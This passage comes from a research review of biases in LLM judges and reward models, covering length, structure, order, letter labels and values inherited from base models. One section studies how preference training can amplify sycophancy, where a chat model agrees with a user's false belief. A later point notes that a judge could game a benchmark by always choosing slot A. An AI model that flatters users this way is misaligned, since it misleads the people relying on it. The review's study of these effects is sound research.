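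Length is harder still to explain as an exaggerated pattern in the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the correlation between an answer's length and its being chosen was about the same in the training data as among their participants, who preferred shorter answers. If the labels didn't favor length, the reward models' preference for it must have come from something else. The models may have used length as a substitute for quality on some kinds of question, or the preference may have come from earlier training. Comparing people's preferences with those of judges can't distinguish between these explanations.

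### Who labeled the Skywork data

The paper repeatedly describes the Skywork labels as human choices, which is mostly wrong. This error matters for the claim that reward models inherit and exaggerate human preferences. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of every part of the dataset's first version, which had 81,973 pairs.

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Share | What decided the winner |
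|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Listed as human, but see below |

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested used the second version, which has about 77,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues made it by removing around 5,000 Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with a benchmark, so the proportions barely change.

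The "human" label for WildGuardMix is doubtful. According to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), human annotators labeled the test set. For the training set, language models wrote answers under instructions to refuse or comply, and GPT-4 checked whether each answer fit its intended category. People audited a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the question. Liu and colleagues used only the training set, which they turned into preference pairs with a fixed rule rather than human comparisons. The rule prefers the refusal if the request is harmful and the compliant answer if it is harmless. They then kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already got right.

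HelpSteer2, with about 9% of the pairs, is the only part clearly labeled by people. If the 2,500 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined were a random sample, people labeled only about 235 of them. The 65.5% preference for structure mainly reflects ArmoRM's labels.

ArmoRM itself derives partly from the judgments of other language models. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it on a Llama 3 reward model by Dong and colleagues, who had assembled a mixture of about 700,000 pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels in that mixture. Wang and colleagues then trained ArmoRM to predict 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and to combine them into one score.

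They found that most of these ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so they corrected for it:

corrected rating = original rating − λ × verbosity rating

They chose λ separately for each rating so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This may explain why the Skywork labels don't seem to favor long answers. However, the correction removes a correlation with predicted verbosity, not word count, and it guarantees zero correlation only on the reference dataset.

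ArmoRM also has quirks that no human rater intended. Liu and colleagues noticed that it often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than answers from 70-billion-parameter models. They took this for a bias and subtracted small amounts from the scores by hand so that the larger models scored higher.

The content of the data matters too. Half of the Magpie pairs concern mathematics and another 14% concern code. Step-by-step structure and technical vocabulary may well be more closely associated with correct answers in those pairs than in replies to the short everyday questions that participants judged. A reward model could learn from sensible labels on mathematics problems to favor structure everywhere, which would be the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe.

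Preference training could still be the source of the biases, since the mechanism works the same way whoever supplies the labels. But this undermines the comparison with human taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that jargon did better in the training labels than with their participants, and suggested that isolating jargon made it more noticeable to people. A simpler possibility is that the two sets of judgments came from different kinds of labeler.

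### Amplification through machine labels

Machine labels can make amplification worse because a reward model labels the same pair the same way every time. When raters pick the list 55% of the time, a first reward model learns a weight of 0.20 for lists. If it then labels new pairs for a second model, it picks the list in every pair that is otherwise equal. The second model is therefore trained on a 100% preference for lists, and the fitted weight, ln(p / (1 − p)), grows without limit as p approaches 1. Only the length of training and other safeguards keep it finite.

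The second model's scores now imply near certainty about something on which the original raters were almost evenly divided. Real answers differ in many ways besides lists, so the effect on any one feature will be smaller. But Magpie's method of building pairs also tends to amplify ArmoRM's preferences. For each prompt, Magpie used ArmoRM to score five answers from a single model, then labeled the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and the lowest "rejected". This keeps the two answers that ArmoRM's preferences, good or bad, separated most.

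Machine labelers also differ from one another. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that score answers on a written list of behaviors, with a visible weight for each. The researchers fitted these models to the preferences of machine labelers instructed to follow Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight on sycophancy was still positive when Gemma supplied the labels, but it was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Written instructions against a bias thus didn't reliably keep it out of the labels.

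### Length in ordinary answers

Rewritten pairs isolate a feature, but they may exaggerate its importance, because the answers that judges normally compare also differ in content. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared people and judges on ordinary answers. Its 2,205 pairs came from five models' answers to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve prompted judges then made the same comparisons with the two answers in both orders.

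On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people chose it 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favored longer answers more than people did. By criterion, the gap was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and smallest for relevance, at 1.4. By language, it was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu. In Hindi, where the annotators favored long answers especially strongly, and in Yoruba, the judges chose the longer answer slightly less often than people did.

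An average gap of 4.7 points is far smaller than the 26-point gap between people and reward models on the rewritten length pairs. Some of the difference may come from the two studies testing different judges. But we would also expect this difference if judges use length mostly to choose between answers of similar quality. Ordinary answers usually differ in quality, and a clear difference in quality can outweigh a preference for length.

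The gap also depends on how much the lengths differ. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. The judges may be giving too much weight to length, but Mikhailov and colleagues point out that content varies along with length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wordiness.

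Random errors by the annotators could produce a similar pattern. Only one person labeled each pair, although someone else reviewed the work. Suppose people and judges would both favor the longer answer 65% of the time without errors, but the annotator makes a random mistake in one pair out of six. The annotators' rate then falls to 60%, and this five-point gap is almost exactly the one in the study. Random mistakes pull a rate toward 50%, so they have little effect when neither answer is much longer and a larger effect when one answer is strongly favored. The judges also make random errors, which would hide some of their preference. With several annotators per pair, researchers could estimate the human error rate and correct for it.

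### How a small tilt toward agreement grows

The arithmetic so far concerns what a judge learns from labels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend it to the chat model that learns from the judge. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. They then define the raters' bias on a prompt as an average over all pairs with one answer of each kind:

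B = average of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the reward model will on average score agreeing answers higher exactly when B is positive. B is the same log-odds as in the list example, so if agreement wins every pair with a probability of 55%, B is 0.20.

Because B averages log-odds, a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model on average favors correction. The overall win rate in a dataset, which most studies report, therefore doesn't determine whether the reward model will favor agreement or correction.

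The next stage is training the chat model. In the idealized version, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(k × score)

The number k measures how strongly training favors high scores. If every agreeing answer scores 0.20 more than every correcting one, and the chat model originally agreed half the time, it will agree 55% of the time when k is 1. At k = 5 the figure is 73%, and at k = 20 it is 98%, so a preference that was barely visible in the labels becomes almost universal behavior. The shift is small if the chat model was already nearly certain to agree or to correct, because this training only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give.

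Shapira and colleagues tested parts of this theory on factual questions. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to each question, or had the user challenge a correct answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. Public reward models gave the correcting answers a higher average score on most prompts, but favored the agreeing answers on roughly 30% to 40%. This is consistent with the result that the Skywork reward models favored flattery no more than people did.

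The researchers had a chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less likely on the others. Optimization can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether the reward favors agreement or correction.

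The experiments support the second half of the theory better than the first. Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt in reward models but not the raters' bias on the same prompts, so they haven't shown that the tilt came from raters. Their proofs also assume unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any pattern, which excludes a reward model that favors agreement because it can't tell that the user is wrong. Their conclusion that sycophancy is a feature of the preference distribution and not a failure of reward modeling follows largely from these assumptions. They also see their analysis as support for using feedback from machines or written rules to avoid the biases of human annotators, but Gemma's labels gave positive weight to sycophancy, which is a reason for caution.

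Shapira and colleagues offer a testable idea about raters. People who label answers to a prompt they wrote may prefer agreement because they share the prompt's mistaken belief, while independent raters often won't share it. If so, reward models trained on labels from people judging replies to their own questions should be more sycophantic. That would fit the strong preference for validating invalid claims among Chatbot Arena voters, who write their own prompts. But Arena differs from other datasets in other ways, and Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested the idea by training reward models on both kinds of label.

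The theory may also help explain why the prompted judges chose flattering answers so much more often than the reward models did. Prompted judges are chat models, and if their developers trained them heavily on a reward that slightly favored agreement, they could favor agreement much more strongly than the reward did. That preference would have to carry over from answering users to grading answers, which the experiments didn't test. The difference could also have arisen before preference training, since instruction tuning alone made all three open models that Yang and colleagues tested more likely to agree with users.

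## Preferences for answer order and option labels

Raters are a plausible source of a judge's preference for long, confident and agreeable answers, since such answers appeal to people at least some of the time. It is harder to see how raters could teach a judge to favor the answer that comes first or the one labeled "B". These biases concern the layout of the prompt, and they mainly affect prompted judges that compare two answers side by side. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores.

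### Position or label

In most comparison prompts, the first answer is labeled A, so a judge that keeps picking A could be favoring either the position or the letter. The only way to tell which is to use a prompt where the first answer isn't labeled A.

The forum post *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes a test in which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was asked whether snippets of film reviews were negative or positive. The test varied both the letters that labelled the options and the order of the options.

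| Options in the order shown | Option the model favored |
|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | (B) Positive |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | (B) Negative |
| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | (B) Positive |
| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | (B) Negative |

The first result alone would fit two known human biases, toward positive responses and toward the most recent option. The second result rules out a positivity bias and the last two rule out a recency bias, so the remaining explanation is a preference for the letter B. With the original prompt, the model classified 100% of the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. Changing the labels to (P) and (N) changed these figures to 75% and 96% and raised overall accuracy from about 58% to 86%.

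The researchers said that, as far as they knew, people don't tend to prefer choices labeled B, and they weren't sure what in the training data could have caused the model to prefer them. Commenters replied that a language model imitates the text it has seen, including tests people have written. One former tutor had always told students to guess B when in doubt, and recalled a state exam on which 38% of the correct answers were B. If test writers' habit of favoring B is the cause, the bias comes indirectly from people, through pretraining text, rather than from anyone's taste in answers.

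### Why a model might favor a letter

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied this kind of bias in 20 models. They treat the probability that a model picks a letter as the product of two parts:

P(letter) ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the answer beside it

Suppose a judge has a prior of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and its belief in the better of two answers is 0.55. If the better answer is A, multiplying prior by belief gives 0.22 for A and 0.27 for B, so the judge picks B. If the better answer is B, the products are 0.18 and 0.33, and it picks B again. If its belief were 0.8, it would pick the better answer in either order. A prior therefore matters most when the answers are close in quality, which fits a finding cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that order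 effects are strongest in such cases.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether letters or positions mattered more by measuring how much a model's accuracy varied with the location of the correct option. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B could appear anywhere in the list, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the variation.

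That conclusion fits GPT-3.5 better than some of the other models. Removing the letters reduced the variation only from 8.5 to 7.0 for Llama 30B, and increased it from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B. For these open models, the test without letters also used a different method to determine the answer, comparing the probabilities of the full options, so the remaining variation doesn't measure position bias alone.

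Frequency is the simplest source for a prior, but frequency in the training text can't fully explain it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that language models given a few worked examples lean toward common tokens and toward the most frequent and most recent labels in those examples. However, Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among Llama models of four sizes trained on the same data. On questions with equally many correct answers at each letter, Llama 30B picked A most often (34.6%) and GPT-3.5 picked C (32.3%). Both should have favored B if test writers' preference for B explained everything. Zheng and colleagues suspect an interaction between the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings, but they did not test this.

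### Why a model might favor a position

Another possible cause of position bias is the model's architecture, which doesn't depend on raters or text. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer updates every token by mixing in information from other tokens. A rule called the causal mask limits each update to information from the token itself and earlier tokens.

If three tokens each draw equally on themselves and any earlier tokens, the third is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. The second layer mixes them again, but by then the second token is half made of the first. The first token's share of the third rises to 61%, while the second's falls to 28% and the third's own to 11%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified network of such layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the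 number of layers grows.

Position encoding, which tells the model where tokens are, often works in the opposite direction. Common versions weaken the connection between distant tokens and so favor recent text. In one simple version, each additional token of distance multiplies the strength of the connection by e^(−m), and Wu and colleagues show that after t layers the most influential token lies about

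t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back. Suppose a judge gives its verdict right after reading two answers of 200 tokens each, and m is 0.1. With 10 layers, the most influential token is about 95 tokens back, in the second answer. With 40 layers, it is about 380 tokens back, in the first. The same two mechanisms can thus favor either answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item in a list, with the match equally likely to be anywhere. The networks still did better when the match came early, and adding layers strengthened this bias. Since the training data favored no position, the bias must have come from the architecture. But when the match was always first or last during training, networks with position encoding learned to favor both ends of the list.

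Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed the attention mask and the positions in existing judges so that neither answer counted as the earlier one. This makes the verdict the same in both orders, without retraining. The accuracy of Llama 3 70B on the reasoning questions in RewardBench rose from 78.9% to 87.6%. The experiment shows how order reaches the verdict, but not why the judge used it, because removing information about order removes the bias whether the architecture or the training data produced it.

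Results from the unmodified judges give some support to the idea that depth matters. A Qwen 1.5 chat model with 4 billion parameters was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. For the 110-billion-parameter version, the figures were 87.2% and 75.7%. Wu and colleagues' theory predicts this shift toward the first answer, since larger models usually have more layers. But models of different sizes differ in other ways too, and the 7B and 32B versions showed almost no preference for either position.

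### Before and after fine-tuning

If preference training created these biases, models that have only been pretrained should not have them. Zheng and colleagues tested several models before and after preference training. The table shows how much accuracy varied with the position of the correct option, as a standard deviation in percentage points. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday reasoning questions.

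| Model | MMLU, pretrained only | MMLU, fine-tuned | CommonsenseQA, pretrained only | CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 13.5 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 12.8 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Falcon 40B | 6.7 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 6.5 |

The bias exists before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased the bias for three of the four models on MMLU but reduced it for all four on CommonsenseQA, so it did not consistently make the bias larger or smaller. Fine-tuning can also change which option a model favors. Falcon 40B did best on MMLU when the correct answer was C before fine-tuning, and when it was D afterward. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that a lean toward "A" on survey questions was about as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models.

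As with hedging, these comparisons can't separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning. They also rely on the probability of the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust than such tests suggest when they are assessed on the answers they write out. Choosing the correct option on an exam is also a different task from comparing two essays.

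### The size of the effect in recent judges

In actual judging, Mikhailov and colleagues found that their judges picked the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons on average, and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. The rates varied widely between judges, as this selection shows.

| Judge | First slot won in both orders | Second slot won in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7% | 3.5% |
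| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% |

The preference for the first position was also about three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness, and it was stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

The same judge can favor different positions on different tasks. GPT-4o-mini favored the first slot in Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that on SummEval, a set of news summaries, the model picked the second slot in both orders 273 times and the first slot in both orders 27 times. Its architecture and training were presumably the same in both studies, so neither can have given it a fixed preference for one position. The length of the texts and the wording of the prompt must also matter.

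Newer and larger models tend to have less position bias, but not always. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges given each pair in both orders. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They had predicted gaps below 5 points for three reasoning models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's was that small. The gap was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2.

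On exam questions, reasoning seems to help more. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option through all four positions and compared the best and worst accuracy. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced the difference from 8.1 points to 1.5. For GPT-5.2, the difference stayed at 3.6 points in English and was 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning can find the correct answer to an exam question, but a judge comparing two good essays may have little besides their order on which to base a choice.

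Some reported position bias may be self-preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose answer A on 21 questions (72%, p = 0.024) and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 (59%, p = 0.458), so only GPT-4o-mini's lean was statistically significant. Yagubyan interprets that lean as a preference for the first answer. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, and the paper also says that the order varied randomly between trials. The judge may therefore have been favoring its own answers, as Yagubyan partly acknowledges.

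### Order effects in people

Defenders of the rater explanation can reply that people have order effects too. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of the judgments that weren't ties, on every criterion except safety. This may be an order effect, or the better answers may have come first more often. Only one person labeled each pair, so there is no reversed version to compare.

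Even if raters favor the first answer, a judge trained on their labels has no obvious way to learn that preference, because preference data usually doesn't record which answer the rater read first. Suppose raters pick the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the order is random, an answer with a list comes first in half of the pairs, where it wins 60% of the time, and second in the other half, where it wins 40%, so it wins 50% overall. The order effect adds noise to the labels but doesn't favor any kind of answer.

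The risk is greater when developers train a judge on prompts that contain both answers and ask for a letter. If the prompts keep the order that the raters saw, the correct verdict will be "A" 60% of the time, and the judge can learn to favor A. Shuffling the answers again after labeling brings this down to 50%. Careless formatting could bias a judge far more than human order effects. According to Norman and colleagues, RewardBench originally placed every correct answer in slot A, so a judge trained on data in that format could get a perfect score by always choosing A.

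Models' biases often don't resemble human ones. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions and found that they generally did not reproduce people's response biases, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. That paper also cites work by Braun, in which models tended to answer "No" in English, while people tend to agree with whatever a survey asks.

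## What happens when the base model changes and the preference data do not

Comparing checkpoints of one model shows when a bias appears but not why, because each stage of training adds new data and builds on the earlier stages. A more direct test of the pretraining explanation is to give two base models the same later training and see whether their biases still differ.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

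An early study seemed to be evidence against pretraining as the source of models' biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested language models for three biases known from human psychology. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average, such as a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. Belief bias is judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is rather than by its logic. The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior product changes someone's choice between two others.

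The researchers measured how often a model chose a particular answer with and without the bias's trigger in the question. The bias score is the difference between the two rates, so a model that chose the answer 90% of the time with the trigger and 70% without it would score 0.20.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
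| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, after RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained only | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained only | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The pretrained models showed little or no certainty effect or belief bias, and the tuned models showed both. The decoy results were mixed.

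But a low score can also mean that a model isn't really answering the question. In the decoy test, the pretrained GPT-3 model chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. Among the GPT-3 models, belief bias also rose with accuracy on the logic problems, as we would expect if a model can only show the bias once it can do the task.

The pretrained Mistral model showed a stronger hint of a hidden bias. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few sample questions with answers, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. The samples had nothing to do with certainty and the model's weights didn't change, so the model probably had the tendency already. However, the other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with sample questions.

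### Swapping the instruction data

In their 2025 follow-up, Itzhak and colleagues suggested that pretraining may create biases that show up in a model's answers only after fine-tuning, which would reconcile these results with a pretraining origin. If so, two base models tuned on the same instructions should show different biases, and one base model tuned on two sets of instructions should show similar ones.

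Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the existing instruction-tuned versions differed so much. For example, the belief bias score on valid arguments was −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. The tuned OLMo had been trained on Tulu-2, a set of chatbot dialogues, and the tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. They then tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases. The table shows the average scores for three of the biases.

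| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing effect, a sensitivity to how equivalent facts are worded, depended on the base model and hardly at all on the instruction data. It was stronger in all six OLMo runs than in any of the six T5 runs. Belief bias on valid arguments was negative in every OLMo run and positive in every T5 run. Negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight, seems to depend on the instruction data. But the three runs of OLMo with Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10, so that pattern may be due to chance.

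To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space. They then checked whether the points grouped better by base model or by instruction data, using a measure called the silhouette score. For each model,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. An average near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and an average near 0 means that they overlap.

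The average silhouette score was 0.104 for groups based on the pretrained model, 0.028 for groups based on the instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. So the base model mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. On average, two models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than two with different bases, and for models with the same instruction data the difference was about 4%. When Itzhak and colleagues used separate scores for each test scenario instead of one average per bias, the silhouette scores were closer, at 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data.

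T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size, so the differences between them may not come from their pretraining text. A second comparison partly addresses this problem by using six models that other groups had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Three were built on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B, two base models that are much more alike than T5 and OLMo. The silhouette score was again higher when the models were grouped by base model (0.096) than by instruction data (0.014). However, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split would match the base models one time in ten.

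Even if a bias clearly depends on the base model, it may not have been there from the start, because the base model might instead make it easier for later training to create that bias. Before tuning, the belief bias scores on valid arguments were 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5, so the researchers inferred the latent bias and did not observe it. Their experiment also didn't include preference training or judging.

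### Reward models that favor "freedom" or "love"

Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The models scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. None of these is the correct answer, so a consistent preference for one kind can't reflect quality.

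When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the prompt would have ranked them highly in both cases. The two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

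This is a moderate difference in emphasis, not a conflict between opposite values. Among the ten highest-scoring answers from the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues found an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. For the Gemma-based models, they found five communion words and no agency words.

Rankings of words about morality differed in a similar way. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference was in the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the results for those three categories may reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly rather than a difference in values.

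Other differences between the ten models complicate the comparison. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Their developers also used different preference data and training methods. An earlier study by the same group found that the base model explained over a quarter of the differences in how reward models rank words. It included a more closely matched pair, a Gemma model and a Llama model that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

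### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should also appear in the models they were built on. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. In the instruction-tuned versions, agency words again ranked higher for Llama and communion words for Gemma, and the pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions showed the same split, so later training can't have created the difference, though it may have changed its size.

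The researchers also expressed the difference between the two models as a reward. The mathematics comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023). It starts from the formula that Shapira and colleagues use for the growth of sycophancy, with 1/β in place of k. If training against a reward changes a model's probabilities from p₁ to p₂, then

p₂(y | x) = p₁(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

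where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The log ratio, log(p₂/p₁), therefore ranks the answers exactly as the reward does. We can recover a reward from two models this way even if nobody wrote one down, so researchers call it an implicit reward. If p₁ comes from Gemma and p₂ from Llama, the log ratio describes a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

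In practice, the log ratio gives too much importance to answers that neither model would give. The table shows the problem with made-up probabilities.

| Answer | Gemma's probability | Llama's probability | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 1% | 20% | 3.00 | 0.31 |
| Love | 40% | 10% | −1.39 | −0.35 |
| Meaningless fragment | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | almost 0 |

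By log ratio, the meaningless fragment is Llama's most distinctive answer, because Llama is a thousand times as likely as Gemma to produce it. But neither model will ever produce it in practice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ (p₁ + p₂) × log(p₂ / p₁)

An answer now gets a large positive or negative score only if at least one of the models is reasonably likely to give it. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest weighted scores.

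They then compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the question about the greatest thing ever. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The weighted score is useful for finding the biggest differences between two models, but it isn't independent evidence that reward models inherit them. It is calculated only from the models' log probabilities, and any two models have an implicit reward, whatever made them different. The weighting also changes the order of the answers, so the weighted score is not the reward in Rafailov and colleagues' formula.

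### Two bases trained on the same preference pairs

The best evidence of inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps to track the difference between the two.

In the run on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stabilized with more than half of the training still to go. As it narrowed, the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised its scores for words such as "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The researchers tracked these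 changes on a single prompt.

The gap may have stopped narrowing because the preference pairs contained little relevant information. Many Skywork pairs concern mathematics or code, and probably very few compare an answer about freedom with one about love. If the labels don't favor either kind of answer, training on them would not push the two models to converge. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

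They found that more data did help. They trained other Llama and Gemma models on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. It took about 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference between the two base models, and the source of the pairs mattered little.

Even that many pairs didn't close the gap with Qwen2.5 3B as a third base model. The Qwen-based reward model favored communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. In the Skywork run, the gap didn't narrow and may have widened. The figure of 100,000 pairs is therefore specific to two base models and one pair of values, not a general threshold for removing inherited biases.

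Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But this result may depend on the training method, which Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. An ordinary reward model discards the part of the base model that predicts text. Yang, Ding and colleagues keep it and train the model on both tasks at once:

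total penalty = (1 − α) × preference penalty + α × text-prediction penalty

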